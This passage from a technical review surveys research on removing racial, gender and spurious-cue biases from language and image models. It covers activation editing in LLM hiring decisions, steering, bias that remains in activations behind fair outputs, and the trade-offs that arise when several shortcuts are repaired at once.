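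All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction that Arcuschin and colleagues later found in their search for unverbalized biases. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted the Meta careers page's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, and adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Reading the reasoning didn't help detect the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviewing Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning about them never mentioned race or gender. For one of these résumés, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" and rejecting "Todd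 Baker", citing the same military background as a strength for Williams and a concern for Baker.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3. They could not edit the commercial models because the method requires access to a model's internals.

The researchers computed the directions for race and gender from a synthetic dataset unrelated to the résumés. The dataset, from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, consists of 116 short decision scenarios written by a language model, in which the person's race and gender can vary. For each layer and attribute, they averaged the activations for the two groups, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation. They then scaled the result to length one to get a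 direction u.

Projection would set every activation's position along u to zero. But zero may be far from where either group normally lies. *Affine concept editing*, a technique the study took from Marshall and colleagues, moves the position to the midpoint between the groups instead. If r₊ and r₋ are the two group averages, the midpoint is

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

and the edited activation is

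$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

Suppose u = (1, 0) and the average positions along it are 3 for men and 1 for women, so the midpoint is 2. An activation of (2.8, 5) has a position of 2.8, so the edit subtracts 0.8 from its first coordinate and gives (2, 5). The same résumé with a woman's name might have produced (1.3, 5), which also becomes (2, 5), so later layers receive identical inputs. Projection would turn both into (0, 5), which removes the difference equally well but puts the activation well outside the range the model normally produces.

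In early trials, setting the positions to zero worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. The midpoint edit worked on all four models. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to both attributes, at every layer and for every word or word fragment in the text.

The edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. Dividing by the standard deviations usually tilts u away from the difference between the group means, so part of that difference can remain after the edit. The evidence for the method is its effect on decisions, and a linear probe might still detect race or gender in a model whose decisions look fair.

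### Remaining bias and side effects

With the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including for different companies and with the top-10% rule. This result is stronger evidence than most on debiasing because the directions came from short synthetic scenarios and the test used real résumés in much longer prompts. Earlier work by Nguyen and Tan removed about half of the racial bias from two smaller models, but their edit transferred poorly from one prompt template to another.

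A further test removed names and pronouns. The researchers added a line to each anonymous résumé listing the candidate as an "Active Member" of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate. Georgetown University and Emory University, which are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing, signalled a White one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so deleting names would not have made the process neutral. The edit greatly reduced these gaps too, even though its race direction came from scenarios unrelated to colleges.

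Colleges differ in prestige and academic focus as well as in the race of their students, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. The success of the edit suggests that race is the explanation, but this evidence would be weaker if the race direction also encoded something like prestige, a possibility the study did not test.

The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to measure how much the edit reduced the models' general performance. They also recorded how the edit changed the share of all candidates each model accepted.

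| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Acceptance before, realistic prompts | Acceptance after, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the simple setting, where the models had shown little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

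Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. That seems unlikely to explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising every candidate to the level of the most favoured group would have lifted the average by only about 12. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer would miss by checking only the gap between groups.

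The study covered two racial groups, two genders and one line of work. Its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use, and its models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Adding a fixed vector instead

A midpoint edit moves each activation by an amount that depends on where it started, while *steering* usually adds the same vector to every activation. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried steering on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with race as the attribute in both.

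To find the steering vector, they compared the model's activations on counterfactual pairs. In one version of the pairs, they changed only the race column. In the other, a language model also adjusted any columns it judged race would affect. They learned a vector from each version of each dataset and tested all four on both tasks.

At the strength they chose, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 0.018 to 0.154 in seven of the eight cases and rose by 0.165 in the other. Vectors from the simple race swaps usually produced the larger reductions, but one of them lowered accuracy by 5.5 and 4.3 points on the two tasks. Vectors from the language model's pairs lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

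Anderson and colleagues take the transfer between tasks as a sign that the model represents race in a similar way in both. But adding a large enough vector to every activation could also make all of the model's predictions more alike, which would shrink the effect of race along with every other effect. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control. In the one failure, the effect of race first fell as the researchers increased the strength, then rose again, which illustrates a risk of adding a fixed amount.

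### From a named bias to a direction

These methods differ in how much labelled data they need once somebody has named the attribute. Simai and colleagues train on an attribute label for every activation. LEACE needs enough labelled examples to estimate the group means and the covariance. Karvonen and Marks needed no labelled résumés, because a language model had written scenarios in which race and gender varied.

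That last approach fits well with the discovery methods that describe a bias in words. Arcuschin and colleagues' search, for instance, already generates two versions of many inputs for each factor it tests. The difference between the two versions' average activations would give a candidate direction. That direction would also include any side effects of the rewriting, so the pairs would need the same quality checks as in an audit.

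An edit also targets only the attributes chosen in advance. Karvonen and Marks removed directions for race and gender, but their procedure doesn't target a preference for formal writing or fluent Spanish. Each of those preferences would need its own direction, and someone would first have to discover that the model had it.

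## Why a removed bias can remain or return

A repaired model can pass a bias test while the bias remains in its activations, where a new prompt or further training might let it affect decisions again. The repair can also damage useful features or make the model do worse on inputs where another spurious cue leads to wrong predictions. A test that measures the wrong thing will miss these problems.

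### Equal decisions, unequal activations

In the draft paper *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B, an open language model from Google, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications and had it approve or deny each application. The applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Only the names differed, with one typical of White applicants and the other of Black applicants.

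The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name (p = 0.83 on McNemar's test). Its confidence, measured as the gap between its scores for the two answers, showed no significant difference either, which rules out a sizeable bias in confidence that left the answers unchanged.

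The activations did differ. For each layer l, the researchers subtracted one activation in each pair from the other and averaged the results:

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{Black}}_{i,l} - h^{\text{White}}_{i,l}\big)$$

The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it just before answering.

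The difference between the two versions was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it seems to have grown between those layers mainly because the activations did. The final drop may also be partly a general rescaling. The activations for the two versions pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before, which would be odd if the model had specifically removed the difference between them.

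### Reversing the decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the applicants with White-associated names. With a multiplier of 40, adding the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials. When they steered in the opposite direction, most of the applicants with Black-associated names whom the model had denied stayed denied.

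The difference vector from a later layer also worked when the researchers inserted it at layer 24. A strength of 10 was enough for the vector from layer 46 to reverse all 32 approvals. The researchers take this as evidence that the later layers still carry information about race, not just noise. It doesn't show that the later information has a stronger effect, because the vector from layer 46 is much longer to begin with.

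A placebo analysis used pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference vector was much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions, so the original effect probably doesn't come from arbitrary differences between names. But both vectors were multiplied by the same number, so the shorter one also produced a weaker intervention, which may partly explain why it reversed fewer decisions. Placebo vectors scaled to the original length would be a better control.

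The results varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions and had a growing internal difference, but steering worked best on approved applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma-3. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably reverse decisions. In the layers where steering had an effect, it disrupted the model so much that the two permitted answers had a combined probability below 50%.

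The researchers also looked for race in Gemma-3 using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features at four layers. They ranked the features by how much each varied with race after accounting for the financial details, but the top ones didn't correspond to any racial category. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have had too few features. Someone who searched only for a race feature would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent race.

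### Does artificial steering show a real risk?

Changing the name on an application shifts the activations by the average difference, and approval rates stayed equal under that change. The strongest steering made the shift 40 times larger, about 40% of the size of the activations, which is more than any applicant's name would cause. The experiment shows that information about race in Gemma-3's middle layers can affect the decision, but not that it would do so with an ordinary prompt.

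Karvonen and Marks's hiring study is better evidence of a practical risk, because realistic details in the prompt were enough to bring out racial gaps in models that had treated candidates almost equally. The models included Gemma-3 12B, and all the gaps favoured Black candidates. In the mortgage study, pushing the same model's activations towards the Black average led to denials. Hiring and lending are different tasks, but using the steering result to predict who would lose out in hiring would have given the wrong answer. Steering therefore seems more useful for justifying tests on more prompts than for predicting what those tests will find.

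Tripathy and Buckmann also found that reworded prompts and light fine-tuning could make the decisions biased, although such fine-tuning may teach a new bias as well as revive an old one. They suggest that regulators could ask developers to show that injecting demographic differences doesn't systematically change a model's decisions. This test would need a limit on the strength of the injection, since a strong enough injection can disrupt any model. They leave open whether developers should remove racial information altogether, because it may have legitimate uses.

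### Corrections that come too late

A local correction can fail because the cue's influence has already spread. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran image classifiers on pairs of images, one with a cue such as a water background and one without it. At each layer, they took the activations at the cue's location in the original image and replaced them with those from the cue-free image. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

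$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

where z(x) is the class score for the original image, z(x′) the score for the cue-free image and z_l the score after the replacement at layer l. Suppose the waterbird score is 5 with the water and 2 without it. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer gives 4.7, W is only 0.1.

In 86% to 93% of the pairs, W fell to a low value and stayed there, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this *evidence lock-in*. The best correction before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction after it.

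This happens partly because each layer of an image network combines information from different parts of the image, so evidence of water eventually reaches the positions that show the bird. A late correction can still help if it isn't limited to the cue's original location. In the same study, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 89.8%. Wang and Lu's method, which chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs the activations there, reached 93.8%, but it needs a mask that shows where the cue is.

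They also measured how much each method's predictions differed from its predictions on the cue-free images, where a lower score means the background had less influence. Standard training scored 0.89, last-layer retraining 0.61 and their method 0.14. So although last-layer retraining had closed most of the accuracy gap, the background still had a substantial influence on its predictions.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

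A language model should be able to recognise that a name is usually a woman's without assuming that an engineer is a man. If the same features serve both purposes, removing the stereotype will also remove the knowledge. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether this happens in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a race or gender to 400 names and 41 professions, and an education level to the professions. They then switched off SAE features and repeated the questions.

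The names have expected answers, so the researchers measured accuracy. For the professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's distribution of answers P and a reference distribution R:

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. Features were chosen by their effect on the probability of the answer (attribution), by how closely their activity tracked a demographic label (correlation), or by both.

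| Features switched off | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, chosen by attribution | Gender bias −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, chosen by attribution | Race bias −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, chosen by correlation | Little change in race bias | −14.5% |
| Race, chosen by both | Race bias up by more than 95% | About the same |
| Education, chosen by attribution | Education bias +75.5% | – |
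| Education, chosen by correlation | Education bias −30.7% | – |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic knowledge depend on largely separate mechanisms. The race result supports this because bias fell sizeably with little loss of accuracy. The gender result is weaker evidence because the bias hardly changed. If a model labelled 90% of professions as male, a drop to 89% would reduce this measure of bias by about 6%.

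The increase in education bias came from *prior collapse*: with the attribution features switched off, the model defaulted to the most common answer, a bachelor's degree, for many professions. Its answers for teachers had covered several levels of education but became entirely "Bachelor". The features had apparently contributed to bias but also helped the model tell professions apart.

Averages also hid opposite changes across occupations. Removing the race features chosen by attribution greatly reduced race bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Many of the features chosen by attribution responded to formal or technical language rather than words for race or gender. Someone judging features by their descriptions, as in SHIFT, might not have recognised these as biased.

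The best response is to test each removal on every attribute and task that matters, including those it should not affect. In this study, no single way of choosing features worked for all three attributes, and the failures would not have been obvious in advance.

### When a probe picks up the wrong feature

Many erasure methods find a direction to remove by training a probe to predict the unwanted attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a probe can also rely on features needed for the task, even when the attribute's own features alone would predict it perfectly.

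The proof concerns *maximum-margin* classifiers, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for profession (positive for professors) and the second for gender (positive for men). Four people have these activations:

| Person | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
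| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female professor | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the second number identifies everyone's gender, and the nearest examples are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also identifies everyone's gender, but all four examples are about 1.41 units from its boundary. Maximum-margin training therefore selects the second probe, although half of its weight is on profession.

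Projecting out that probe's direction gives the last column. A classifier that read only the first number used to get everyone's profession right without using gender, but now it can't tell the male professor from the female nurse. A probe can still partly predict gender, so a method that repeats the procedure would train a second probe and project out its direction too, leaving (0, 0) for everyone.

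Kumar and colleagues saw the same kind of damage in real models. They applied repeated projection to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, so a good removal method should have left them alone. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance whenever the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for removal. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

Stopping early isn't a reliable solution. On a synthetic text task, a classifier that had not used the attribute before already depended on it when accuracy had just begun to drop. Changing the attribute changed its predicted probability by about 25%. Adversarial training, which trains the main network to defeat a probe, could also make a previously clean classifier depend on the attribute.

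Using average activations instead of a maximum-margin probe can avoid the problem in the example. If all four kinds of people are equally common, the average is (0, 2) for men and (0, −2) for women. The difference points only along gender, so projecting it out leaves profession intact. This requires balanced data. If most of the men were professors, the difference would include profession as well. Gupta and colleagues' method avoids this by comparing groups within a single class. LEACE also works from group means, so it needs balanced data too.

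Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a model that doesn't use the attribute before applying it to a biased one, to confirm that the method doesn't introduce a dependence. They also suggest training on counterfactual pairs, which doesn't require a probe but works only to the extent that the pairs cover the different forms the attribute can take.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

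Most debiasing experiments use data with one known spurious cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two at once. In its training set, the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of the images.

The researchers then tested several methods, giving them labels for one cue but not the other. The table shows accuracy on each kind of test image minus accuracy on images distributed like the training data. "Equal groups" means training on a subsample with the same number of images from each group.

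| Method | Labels used | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Equal groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Equal groups | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
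| Last-layer retraining | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Every method that used labels for one cue widened the gap for the other cue. Last-layer retraining had the smallest side effects but also fixed the least.

Methods without group labels had the same problem, and the outcome could depend on how long the first model was trained. After one pass through the data, a standard model's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, they matched each about 71% of the time. Just Train Twice reduced the background gap to 8.1 points when its first model trained for one pass, but widened it to 23.3 points with two. The object gap fell from 13.3 points to 5.3 with the second pass.

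The study also found such trade-offs in ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and models learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested. Training on images with altered textures made a ResNet-50 less dependent on texture but more dependent on the watermark when recognising cartons.

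### Lost support or greater reliance?

Li and colleagues describe these results as one shortcut becoming stronger when a method suppresses another. *Peel, Don't Whack* shows that a gap can widen even if the model gives the remaining shortcut no more weight than before. In its simplified linear model, each cue has a fixed strength, and the classifier is right when the following total is positive:

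$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j$$

Here s_core is the strength of the valid feature. The sums cover the remaining spurious cues that agree or disagree with the correct class.

Suppose the bird cue has strength 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. If only the background points to the wrong class, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. Once a repair removes the watermark cue, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The background cue is as strong as before, but the watermark no longer partly offsets it.

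Removing the watermark cue still improves the worst case, in which both cues mislead, by raising the total from −3 to −1. Removing the background cue instead would raise it to 3 − 2 = 1, enough to classify every group correctly. A repair can therefore leave some shortcuts in place, as long as the valid feature outweighs them.

An experiment on Waterbirds images with an added watermark fits this account. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, to 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

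This doesn't prove that lost support explains all of the UrbanCars results. The methods changed the training data in different ways, and some could also have increased the weight on the other cue. A wider gap alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Reporting accuracy for every group is also useful, because worst-group accuracy can rise while some groups do worse.

### Repairing several biases together

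Li and colleagues' solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as one with a replaced background. Another classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows, and the method weights the layers' predictions by that estimate. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points when the background was misleading, 2.7 when the object was, and 5.9 when both were. The method needs no group labels, but someone has to know which shortcuts to edit.

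*Peel, Don't Whack* also used edits, and the results depended on their quality. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with exact replacements of backgrounds and objects, but averaged 72.0% with automatically generated edits. The generator rarely damaged the main object but often failed to change the shortcut.

Edits that change the object are more harmful. In the watermark experiment, the researchers replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of the accepted edits and kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when the repair covered only the background, but fell less when it covered both cues.

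*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) uses labels for every known bias to train a separate network to recognise each spurious attribute. It adds these networks' outputs to the main network's activations while the main network learns the task. It then removes the extra networks and penalises the main one for relying on the directions of their outputs. On handwritten digits with two spurious colours, each matching the digit 99% of the time, accuracy on unbiased images rose from 25.5% to 74.6%.

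The benefit was less clear on CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and the spurious attributes were lipstick and heavy make-up. Accuracy on photographs that contradicted the lipstick correlation rose from 89.1% to 94.5%, but a measure of how much the model exaggerates the correlations in the test data fell only from 0.37 to 0.35. Dwivedi and colleagues say that gender remained partly entangled with make-up.

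*MiMu* (2025), another method for several shortcuts, notes that how shortcuts interact remains poorly understood. Last Layer Ensemble and Dwivedi and colleagues' method both need someone to list the shortcuts first. *Peel, Don't Whack* also tests a version that starts without a list and uses the model's mistakes to propose possible shortcuts. This version produced the 72.0% result on UrbanCars. It can need more than one round to find every shortcut. In one run on the watermarked bird images, it found the watermark only after correcting the background shortcut.

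A shortcut that the search misses would remain in the model. In another experiment, a model trained on images with eight shortcuts was repaired for only four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where only the four unrepaired shortcuts were misleading, so the repair didn't carry over to those shortcuts.

### When measures of bias disagree

Researchers were already concerned in 2019 that debiasing might only hide a bias. Shan and Mueller cite a paper from that year in which Gonen and Goldberg reported that debiasing methods covered up systematic gender biases in word embeddings (which include GloVe vectors) but did not remove them. A method can improve the score it was designed to improve while leaving other traces of the same bias.

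Tests of a model's outputs can disagree too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found little bias when they questioned language models explicitly but systematic stereotypes in a word association test. In the test, the model pairs each word in a list with one of two groups. The score is calculated by adding the shares of stereotypical pairings in two categories of words and subtracting 1. If a model pairs 80% of science words with men and 70% of arts words with women, its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no overall association.

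Asking a model to pair words with groups can reveal associations that direct questions miss, but it doesn't measure the model's internals. It also doesn't show how the model would treat a job applicant, because deciding whom to interview is a different task.

Probe accuracy is also hard to interpret when the unwanted attribute is correlated with the label. Suppose 80% of the professors in a dataset are men and 80% of the nurses are women. A representation that contains only profession still lets a probe guess gender correctly 80% of the time. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the removal worked perfectly, or that some gender information remains but doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training on MultiNLI lowered probe accuracy to about the level the correlation alone would produce, but the classifier still depended on the unwanted attribute.

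They propose a score based on the classifier's predictions instead:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the exceptions}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the exceptions}}\,\right|$$

The score compares the model's accuracy on exceptions, which are inputs that contradict the spurious correlation, with the accuracy of a clean classifier trained on data where the attribute never varies. If the model is right on 60% of the exceptions and the clean classifier on 80%, the score is 0.25, because the model's accuracy is a quarter lower. The clean classifier's errors show how much of the model's error comes from the difficulty of the task. Computing the score still requires labels for the attribute.

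A model can encode an attribute without using it, so measuring its internal representations is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. These measurements can still help identify which decisions to test under new prompts or after retraining.

Tests of a model's decisions can also miss shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual evaluation checks only whether a model avoids specific known shortcuts, not whether it relies on meaningful features. A shortcut can also go undetected when others point to the same answer. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one at a time rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in the model's scores found all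 eight.
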